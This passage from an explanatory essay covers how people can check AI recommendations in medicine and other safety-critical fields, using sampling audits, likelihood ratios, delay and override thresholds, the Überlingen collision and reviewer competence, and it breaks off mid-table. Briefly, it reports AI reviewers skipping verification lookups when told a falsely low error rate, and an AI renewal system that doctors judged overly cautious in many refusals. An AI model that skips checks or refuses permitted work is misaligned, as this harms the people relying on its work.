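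If the first 14 ballots are all for the reported winner, the score reaches 10.15 and the audit ends. Usually the votes are mixed and it takes longer. Lindeman and Stark calculate that the audit needs 120 ballots on average if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55% and 3,860 if it is 52%. The total number of votes has very little effect on the number needed. In California in 2008, about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's win among 13.7 million. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that Texas began its first audit of this kind in November 2026, and that one of the contests was a Senate race with a margin of 12 points. The procedure above would need only a few hundred ballots for that margin, if the reported result is right.

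In a close race, officials need to check far fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the software's reading of it. For a margin of 4% of all ballots cast, a sample of 120 is enough if every reading matches. An error that favoured the reported winner increases the number required, and counting a loser's vote for the winner increases it five times as much as an error that changes the margin by one vote.

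This method could confirm an AI system's conclusion when the conclusion depends on a total. Suppose a system reads 40,000 patient records and reports that most patients on a new drug improved. A doctor could read random records and apply the same stopping rule, as long as each record shows whether the patient improved. The method would not work for the pressure vessel because, unlike one ballot among millions, which hardly ever decides an election, one wrong wall thickness can make the vessel unsafe.

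Some features of the audit are useful in other spot checks. The officials fix their stopping rule before they see any ballots, and they must do the full count if the evidence stays weak. They also need an intact set of original ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that without one, the audit "might be mere theater". Similarly, a hospital that keeps only an AI system's summaries of patient records has no originals to check the summaries against.

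Lindeman and Stark also point out that 100 ballots drawn individually can be almost as informative as 100 whole precincts. Similarly, 100 recommendations spread over a year are usually better evidence than 100 from one week, because those from one week may share the same staff, equipment and software version.

### Reviewing AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The review plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5% to 10%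 of renewals each month. The system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next one starts, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

If doctors found no errors in the first 250 patients, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.2% for the error rate. After 1,250 cases with no errors found, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 0.4% if the doctors caught only 60% of errors.

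In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two agreed in 97% of cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures that journalists obtained from the state. Of 2,317 requests up to September, the AI completed fewer than 600, and in 13 of the reviewed renewals both doctors disagreed with the system over a safety concern. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them.

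The 97% figure is lenient because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves it. Suppose each doctor would independently spot 60% of the unsafe renewals. Both would spot only 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6), so the other 64% would count as appropriate. The second doctor removes some false alarms, and the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is a reasonably good sign, but two doctors can agree on a mistake.

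The doctors also worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they too would miss an illness the patient forgot to mention. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The reviewers may catch almost none of these errors, and a larger sample would not help. The state has since started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians, who would need the patients' full records to find such errors.

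*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a 2025 study of AI-drafted X-ray reports, used a stronger design for its sampled review. The researchers randomly selected an equal number of reports from each radiologist. The reviewers did not know who wrote each report or whether it was written with AI, and none reviewed their own work.

Monthly sampling in Utah will protect few patients directly. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and 20 of them are unsafe. A 10% sample will include about two of the 20, and there is a 12% chance that it will include none. No doctor reviews the other 18 or so. An error that occurs once a month would take ten months on average to appear in a sample, and doctors who recognise 60% of such errors would take about 17 months to find it. Fortune (2026) reported an objection from John Whyte, the head of the American Medical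 Association, that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Sampling can reveal such harm, but only after some patients have received the wrong medicine.

Changes to the system may also make the early results outdated. Doctors considered 31% of the system's refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The system would then approve renewals it used to refuse, and its record on past approvals is poor evidence about those. After any such change, doctors should review a fresh sample that includes plenty of the newly approved renewals.

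Sampling a fixed percentage also gives too little attention to rare but dangerous cases. A mistake with apixaban, a blood thinner on the Utah list, could cause a stroke or serious bleeding. If 20 of the 1,000 monthly renewals were for blood thinners, a 10% sample would include about two. Reviewing all 20 before they reached the pharmacy would add only about 18 reviews to the monthly 100. The doctors would have to calculate the error rate for blood thinners separately, because adding all 20 to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

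## Deciding whether to accept, delay or override

After a check flags or passes a recommendation, the reviewer must accept, delay or override it. The choice depends on how likely the recommendation was to be wrong before the check, how much the result changes that likelihood, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How a result changes the chance of error

Suppose 5% of an AI system's radiotherapy plans have the wrong margin, and a reviewer catches all of them but has a specificity of only 31%, as one physicist did in the study by Court and colleagues. Out of 1,000 plans, this reviewer flags all 50 wrong ones and about 655 of the 950 correct ones. Only 50 of the 705 flagged plans are wrong, or about 7%, compared with 5% of all plans. The reviewer passes the other 295 plans, all of which are correct.

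Odds make this calculation quicker. A 5% chance of error means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. The likelihood ratio of a result compares how often it occurs with wrong recommendations and with correct ones:

likelihood ratio of a flag = catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − catch rate) ÷ specificity

Multiplying the old odds of error by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A flag from this reviewer has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45, which raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.076, or a 7% chance of error (0.076 ÷ 1.076). A pass has a ratio of zero, so it lowers the chance of error to zero.

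The table compares this reviewer with two other checks, starting from a 5% chance of error each time. The rates for the hard rule are invented.

| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of error after a flag | Chance of error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who flags most plans | 100% | 69% | 7% | 0% |
| More selective reviewer | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Hard rule with occasional faulty inputs | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |

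A flag from the hard rule is alarming, but a pass means very little. When a reviewer flags most plans, a flag means little, but a pass is reassuring if the reviewer catches close to 100% of errors. The physicist in the study caught all four margin errors, but someone who catches only half of such errors would still catch four in a row about 6% of the time. If the physicist's true catch rate were 80%, a plan that passed would still have a 3.3% chance of containing an error.

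### When results can be multiplied

If two checks are independent, the reviewer can multiply the odds of error by both likelihood ratios. Two passes from selective reviewers like the one in the table would lower the chance of error from 5% to about 1%, and two flags would raise it to about 65%. The checks are independent only if one reviewer's result doesn't help predict the other's, both among wrong plans and among correct ones.

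Suppose instead that a colleague looks at the same blurred scan, catches only 20% of the errors that the first reviewer missed, and still flags 10% of correct plans. The colleague's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89 instead of 0.44. After both reviewers approve the plan, the chance of error is about 2%, twice the estimate from treating the two reviews as independent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping information as separate. In its model, this neglect and the amount of overlap help determine whether the person, the AI or the two together should decide. If a department has not measured the overlap between two checks, and a single mistake could explain why both passed, it should count the two passes as one.

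Passing a check also lowers only the risk of errors that the check can detect. If 2% of plans have a wrong dose calculation and 3% have a wrong outline, even a perfect recalculation of the dose leaves a 3% chance of a wrong outline. Tracking each type of error separately is therefore safer than applying one likelihood ratio to the total risk.

### The threshold for a delay

Whether a 7% chance of error justifies a delay depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let a needless delay cost 1 and a wrong acceptance cost 50, in any unit, and let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Accepting it costs 50*p* on average. Delaying it costs 1 − *p*, if the extra time is enough to find and correct any error. The two costs are equal when:

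50*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/51, or about 2%

Delaying is better than accepting only when the probability that the recommendation is wrong is above a threshold. In general, that threshold is the harm from a needless delay divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation.

This reasoning comes from medicine. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975 as a way to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

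*The threshold model revisited* sets out the full version of the model, which gives a separate value to each of the four combinations of action and truth. This matters because a delay may not reveal the error. If further examination finds only half of the errors, delaying a wrong recommendation leads to an average loss of 25, and the threshold rises to 1/26, or 3.8%. If nobody can learn anything in the extra time, a delay has no benefit.

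Researchers have not agreed on the best way to set such thresholds, and a ratio of 50 to 1 is a judgement. The ratio often doesn't need to be precise. For example, a plan with a 7% chance of error is above the threshold whether the ratio is 20 to 1 (a threshold of 4.8%) or 100 to 1 (1%).

### Checks that cannot change the decision

With a threshold of 2% and a 5% chance of error, the right choice before any check is to delay, and only a pass from a reviewer can change that. A pass from the selective reviewer leaves a 2.3% chance of error, which is still above the threshold, so that review is not worth doing on its own. The reviewer who flags most plans is more useful here, because that reviewer passes 295 plans in every 1,000, which the department can then accept without delay.

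The selective reviewer can change the decision only if the chance of error beforehand is between about 0.3% and 4.3%. Below 0.3%, the chance of error stays under 2% even after a flag, and above 4.3%, it stays over 2% even after a pass. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the corresponding limits for a medical test, which also depend on the test's likelihood ratios. A series of checks may be worthwhile even when no single check is. For example, passes from two independent selective reviewers would lower the chance of error from 5% to 1%, which is low enough to accept the recommendation.

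### Why an override needs more evidence

A delay makes sense if the recommendation is likely enough to be wrong. An override also requires that the reviewer's own choice be more likely to be right than the recommendation.

Assume that only one answer is right and that both mistakes would do equal harm. Let *s* be the chance that the reviewer's alternative is right when the recommendation is wrong. The alternative is then right with probability *ps*, and the recommendation with probability 1 − *p*. An override is better only if:

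*ps* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/(1 + *s*)

A reviewer who would always find the right answer should override only if *p*, the chance that the recommendation is wrong, is above 50%. The threshold rises to 67% for a reviewer who would find the right answer half the time, and to 83% for one who would find it a fifth of the time. A flag that raises *p* to 7% is therefore far from enough to justify an override.

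In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI system's diagnosis were right only about a third of the time, and even the otology professors were right in only 11 of 26 such cases. When clinicians disagreed with the system at first but then accepted its diagnosis, they were right in 379 of 395 cases. The rejected cases may have been harder, but the comparison still suggests that many clinicians who doubted the system would have done better to ask for another opinion than to rely on their own.

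An override needs less evidence when the alternative is much safer than the recommendation. For example, a doctor who wrongly withholds an optional drug may do little harm. Where several answers are acceptable, as in radiotherapy, the reviewer's plan needs the same checks as the system's, because proving that the system's plan is unsafe does not make the reviewer's plan safe.

### Choosing checks in advance

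A department can do most of this arithmetic before a case arrives. For each type of error, it estimates how common the error is, how much harm it would do, and how long it takes to check for. Comparing a prescription with the signed original might take one minute and catch 90% of cases of an error that affects 1% of plans. Reviewing the outlines might take 20 minutes and catch 60% of cases of an error that affects 2%. If both errors are equally harmful, checking the prescription prevents 15 times as much harm per minute, so it should come first.

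A wrong acceptance does less harm if it can be reversed. If staff would notice the mistake and undo it before it did much damage, the harm might be rated 5 instead of 50, and the threshold for a delay would rise to 17%. The department has to be sure that someone would notice, since a wrong radiation dose may cause no symptoms until long after the treatment is over.

The estimate of how often the system errs should come from a random sample of its work, since a wrong estimate can lead reviewers to skip checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on drafts with a 30% error rate, using reviewers that appear to have been language models. When told the true rate, the reviewers made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3%, they made none in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Skipping lookups saved 21 minutes a draft, but the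 wrong figures lost an average of 135 minutes a draft, because the experiment counted each one as a loss of 600 minutes.

The time available limits the choice of checks, and it also limits what the reviewer can do about a doubt.

| Time available | Checks to make | If a doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Confirm that the case is the right one. Compare the answer with a range and limits written down earlier. Look for blank fields and unexplained warnings. | Use the safe default |
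| Thirty minutes | Compare the inputs with the original records. Confirm the operating range. Run a separate calculation or simulation. Trace the figures that could reverse the conclusion. | Delay, and ask a colleague a specific question |
| One day | Take a new measurement. Ask a colleague to judge the evidence without seeing the recommendation. Re-derive the most doubtful part. | Refuse the recommendation, or send the case to a specialist |

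A reviewer can catch only gross errors in one minute. If smaller errors are common and could do irreversible harm, the department should not use a process that gives the reviewer so little time.

### The case against human review

Some researchers argue that if an AI system is better than its reviewers, their interventions will on average make its decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23).

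The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

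Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but studies of generative AI show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. Only 171 results included the AI working alone, the comparison that matters here. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

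Experts can also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system identified every case of severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Cardiologists working without the system misdiagnosed 20.6% of these cases, and their reporting changed little when they had its help. The researchers had selected the cases, so the misdiagnosis rate in ordinary practice may differ.

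One compromise is to send people only the cases that the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 such questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and people needed to correct it, the gain was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people given the power to override an algorithm usually use it badly. American judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

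Green also warns of false reassurance and gives a court case as an example. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but let judges consider it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green argues that the court should have kept the score out of sentencing until it was satisfied with the score's quality. Oversight also moves the blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found support for these doubts in an experiment where 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI system's advice as readily as a fair one's.

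### Replies to the case against review

Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in safety-critical work some are worse than others. For example, a system might make 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer might catch 10 of them but also flag 30 correct recommendations. The table uses the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless delay and 50 for a wrong action. It assumes that a delay shows whether the recommendation is correct, and that an override fixes real errors but replaces correct recommendations with wrong ones.

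| What happens after a flag | Wrong actions | Needless delays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the recommendations | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The reviewer overrides | 40 | 0 | 2,000 |
| The reviewer delays | 10 | 30 | 530 |

The same reviewer doubles the harm by overriding and nearly halves it by delaying. The evidence against human review is therefore much stronger against letting a weaker reviewer replace the system's answer than against letting that reviewer stop the process while someone finds out more. This defense of human review fails when delay is impossible, as in the last seconds before a collision.

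Some systems are also weaker than the argument assumes. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial of reports on nerve and muscle tests, the AI alone scored 0.70 out of 1, while physicians who used it scored 0.94. Review prevented harm from the system's mistakes and met both of Schlicker and colleagues' standards for successful oversight. However, physicians without the AI also scored 0.94, so the trial gives no evidence that the AI improved their reports.

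Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that people and AI should work apart. Very few of the experiments in their 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better, though that finding is exploratory and does not prove that the division was the cause. Many of the checks described in earlier sections divide the work this way, with the system producing the plan and the physicist confirming facts that the system cannot confirm.

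Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides between them. Using existing data from ten sets of tasks, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person. The second person would have to decide in 22% to 49% of cases.

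This gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice directly stuck to their own correct answer 80% of the time. In safety-critical work, it may be better to delay when the AI and the first person disagree than to let the second person's vote settle it. The method also requires people who can do the task unaided. It did worse than advice with explanations on one task where people's accuracy was barely above chance.

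Another reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer must notice the cues that distinguish a faulty output. It points out that poor displays, too little time and gaps in training can prevent this. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which offer few checkable cues at the time. A radiation dose is easier to check because a separate program can recalculate it.

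This answers only part of Green's argument. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and to get public approval. The arithmetic above supports the demand for evidence, because the benefit of a review depends on catch rates and false-alarm rates that most departments have never measured.

### Rules fixed beforehand

A reviewer under pressure may explain away a warning, as the crew did at Milan. It is therefore better to decide some responses in advance:

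- A stop condition names a result that always halts the process. An example is "no treatment if the two dose calculations differ by more than 5%, or if either fails to run".
- A safe default is the action to take if time runs out. It is not always to do nothing. A pilot who doubts a landing can climb away and try again, but shutting down a cooling pump may be more dangerous than running it.
- An escalation rule gives the name of the person who decides next, how to reach them and how long to wait. It must also say what happens if they don't answer.
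- A priority rule determines which source prevails when two sources conflict and there is no time to investigate.

The need for a priority rule became clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that uses conventional software. If two aircraft are about to collide, their TCAS units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

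A single controller in Zurich was handling traffic at two workstations and noticed the conflict too late. The times below are from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, told the Tupolev again to descend |
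| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were descending, but the controller was busy with another aircraft |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collided |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out twice that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the crew kept descending. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, found that the controller's second instruction had strengthened the crew's belief that descending was right. That instruction was hardly independent confirmation of the first, because it came from the same person with the same incomplete information.

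After TCAS told them to climb, the crew had 36 seconds to decide which instruction to follow, and their manuals did not make the priority clear. One passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS. Either priority could have prevented this collision if both crews had applied it and the controller had known what each aircraft was doing. TCAS was the better choice because it coordinated the two aircraft directly and gave an instruction only after normal separation had failed.

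Seventeen months earlier, in January 2001, the crew of a Boeing 747 over Japan had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, following its own TCAS. The crews avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

International rules that took effect in November 2003 made it clearer whether pilots should follow the collision avoidance system or the controller. The current version, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the system even when it conflicts with the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under procedures from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over the collision avoidance system.

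Even a clear rule has to be kept clear in the manuals. EASA has warned that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard their collision avoidance system if they think they can see the other aircraft. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a near miss in which a Boeing 767 crew received an instruction to climb from the controller and an instruction to descend from the system. The aircraft passed 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally from an Airbus A319.

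Überlingen does not show that a machine should always overrule a person. The TCAS units had current information about both aircraft and a narrow task. An AI system working outside its operating range may have neither advantage. A hospital might reasonably rank a signed prescription or a new measurement above the AI's recommendation.

### A complete review

In this invented example, the physicist has thirty minutes to review an AI system's plan for a patient with a lung tumour beside the spine. The prescription is 55 gray in 20 sessions, starting the next morning. Her department rates the harm of a needless one-day delay at 1 and the harm of treating with a seriously wrong plan at 50, so she should delay if the chance of such an error is above 2%.

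The department has fully re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen plans of this kind and found serious errors in 40. Of these, 15 had a wrong entry, 5 had a wrong dose calculation and 20 had a wrong outline. Before any checks, the chance that this plan has a serious error is therefore 4%, and the physicist cannot accept it without checking it.

Before opening the plan, she looks at the scan and writes that the spinal cord is closest to its limit and that she will refuse the plan if any part of the cord receives more than 40 gray. She then compares the patient's identity, the scan date, the side, the prescription and the margin with the original records and finds that they match. This comparison catches 90% of wrong entries, so the expected number of plans with a wrong entry falls from 15 to 1.5. She also confirms that the tumour, scanner and software version are within the system's operating range.

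The second dose program's result differs from the planning system's by 1.5%, well within tolerance. The program catches 80% of wrong dose calculations, so the expected number that go undetected falls from five to one. Both checks rarely flag correct plans, so she can leave false alarms out of the estimate. The chance of error is now 22.5 ÷ 982.5, or 2.3%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the outlines, so a third dose calculation would barely reduce it.

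She spends eight minutes comparing the outlines with the scan. This check catches 60% of wrong outlines and flags 10% of other plans. If she found nothing, the chance of error would fall to about 1.2% and she could accept the plan. But she notices that the spinal cord outline seems to end too early, while the beams continue below it.

| Step | Minutes | Result | Chance of a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
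| Write down expectations | 2 | Cord should be closest to its limit | 4.0% |
| Compare the inputs | 5 | All match | 2.7% |
| Confirm the operating range | 2 | Within range | 2.7% |
| Run the second dose calculation | 4 | 1.5% difference | 2.3% |
| Compare the outlines with the scan | 8 | Cord outline seems too short | 11% |
| Calculate the dose to the missing part | 6 | 46 gray, above the limit of 40 | Close to 100% |

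An 11% chance of error is enough to justify a delay but far too low to justify an override. She has nine minutes left, so she tests the doubt. She extends a copy of the outline along the cord and uses the dose program to find the highest dose in the added part, which is 46 gray. The planning system had kept the dose to the outlined part at 36 gray but treated the rest of the cord as ordinary tissue.

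A stop condition now applies because no plan may exceed the dose limit for the spinal cord without an oncologist's approval. The physicist does not sign the plan, postpones the first session and calls the oncologist. She could probably lower the dose to the cord by moving a beam, but that would be an override, and she has no time to check how the change would affect the tumour and the lungs.

The next morning, the oncologist receives the scan without either outline and marks where the cord runs. The oncologist's outline matches the physicist's extension. The AI system makes a new plan from the corrected outline, and the physicist repeats every check, because the old results apply only to the old plan. The highest dose to the cord is now 37 gray, the second program agrees to within 2%, and she finds no other fault in the outlines. She signs the plan, and the patient starts treatment that afternoon.

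## How competent the reviewer must be, and how to test it

The physicist in that example was able to stop a dangerous plan for four reasons. She could recognise a spinal cord on a scan and knew how much radiation it tolerates. She knew that wrong outlines were the system's most common serious error. She could run the dose program on a corrected outline, and she could postpone the treatment on her own authority.

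A reviewer who lacks one of these abilities can rarely make up for it with the others. The trainee captain at Milan felt the take-off speeds were strange, but he had little standing to challenge his instructor. A manager with full authority to stop a treatment has no sound basis for using that authority if he cannot tell a bad plan from a good one.

### Which checks need a specialist

Different checks need different abilities, so a department can assign them to different people. The table is a judgement based on what each check involves, because nobody has tested all the checks on both specialists and non-specialists.

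| Check | What the reviewer needs | Can a trained non-specialist do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the inputs with the original records | Careful reading, and knowing which entries people often get wrong | Yes |
| Compare the answer with a limit | A written limit from a specialist | Yes |
| Compare the case with the operating range | A written range, and knowing what can disturb the system's inputs | Yes for listed features, but probably not for an unlisted problem such as a metal hip |
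| Run a second calculation | Practice with the program | Yes, but a specialist must explain any large difference |
| Test whether the answers are consistent | Certainty about how the correct answers must be related | Yes, if the relation depends only on logic |
| Make a rough estimate | Knowing what is normal for this kind of case | Rarely |
| Trace the figures that could reverse the conclusion | Understanding how the conclusion depends on them | Rarely |
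| Compare an outline with the scan | Long practice in reading scans | No |

A department with few specialists could give the simpler checks to an assistant and reserve its specialists for the last three. This works only if the assistant has the authority to stop the process when a check fails, without first having to persuade a busy consultant.

Seniority is a poor guide to which checks a person can do. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case. A department should therefore approve people for specific tasks.

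### Judging an expert without being one

A family doctor who reviews advice about a rare cancer cannot judge the oncology directly. Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that may be available to the novice.

| Evidence | Equivalent for an AI recommendation |
|---|---|
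| The arguments that each expert gives | The system's reasons, and its replies to objections |
| Agreement from other experts | A second system or a colleague |
| Other experts' assessments, including qualifications | Regulatory approval or an outside evaluation |
| Interests and biases | Whether the people who tested the system also sell it |
| Track record | The system's results on past cases |

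A novice can learn something from a debate between two experts without following all of it. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman considers this a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He is much warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. Fluency is probably an even worse sign in a language model, which can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

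Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show when agreement adds no evidence. If a colleague approves everything an AI system recommends, the approval adds none. The same is true if the colleague approves 80% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, because the approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.80, or 1. Rejecting one recommendation in five may make this colleague look careful, but an approval adds evidence that a recommendation is right only if the colleague approves right recommendations more often than wrong ones.

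A novice can often discover a source's interests more easily than its errors. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital has a similar reason to prefer an independent test of an AI system to the vendor's own.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people could assess it in advance, but anybody in Santa Fe could check it on the day by looking up. Similarly, a family doctor who cannot assess a diagnosis now can compare it with the biopsy result next week, and after a hundred such cases will know a good deal about how reliable the system's diagnoses are. Some recommendations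 never become checkable. If a system advises removing a lung that would have stayed healthy, the patient's good health afterwards does not show whether the operation was needed.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find the track records they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, casts more doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. This is an argument for a reviewer with no specialist knowledge to delay the decision and find a specialist when the system and a doctor disagree, instead of choosing the more convincing side.

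### Knowing a field by talking about it

A person can understand a field without working in it. *Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes three levels of expertise, based on sociologists' experience of studying scientists. A sociologist starts with no expertise, and after long contact with the scientists may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field with them in an interesting way. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the field itself.

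Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with the director of their main project about whether the team understood the noise in its detectors well enough to build much larger ones. He was not a physicist, but he could follow the director's technical replies and answer them.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) claim that conversation alone can teach someone to make technical judgements as well as practitioners do. If so, a physicist who has never made a plan by hand could still become a good reviewer by spending years discussing plans with the people who make them. Collins and Evans call the strongest version of their claim a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and it is hard to test because few people have learned a field only by talking about it. They also suggest that such understanding fades without regular contact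 with practitioners, so reviewers might lose it in a hospital where AI had replaced all the planners.

Interactional expertise also lets a reviewer use what other people know. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. The local sheep farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how the sheep behaved and how rainwater ran off the hills. Collins and Evans consider this contributory expertise, and in some respects it exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. It would have been enough for the scientists to learn how to talk to the farmers, without the farmers learning radiation science. An engineer reviewing AI advice about a pump could learn more from the operator who hears it running every day than from another engineer who has only read the data.

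### What regulators require of reviewers

American bank regulators call competent criticism of a model "effective challenge". According to *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, the people who challenge a model should have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

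Independence is a useful addition to the physicist's four abilities, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of plans approved may have all four and still approve a plan they should reject. But the bankers' challenge mostly concerns the model as a whole, from development to monitoring in use, so a bank could do it well and still have loan officers who accept every individual recommendation.

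The guidance is not binding, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The regulators say they excluded these because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves what controls they need.

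Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This duty takes effect on the same dates as the oversight rules in Article 14. Support matters because a competent reviewer with only two minutes per case may do no better than an incompetent one.

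The article sets no catch rate and requires no test, so an employer could point to a diploma and a training course as evidence of competence. The Act's broader duty on AI literacy has become more lenient. Since the July 2026 amendments, organisations must still help their staff understand AI but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

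### How far experience protects

An experiment suggests that specialist training can protect strongly against bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimates were right for half of the residents and wrong by at least 33 percentage points for the other half. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

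| Residents | Right decision with a correct estimate | Right decision with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
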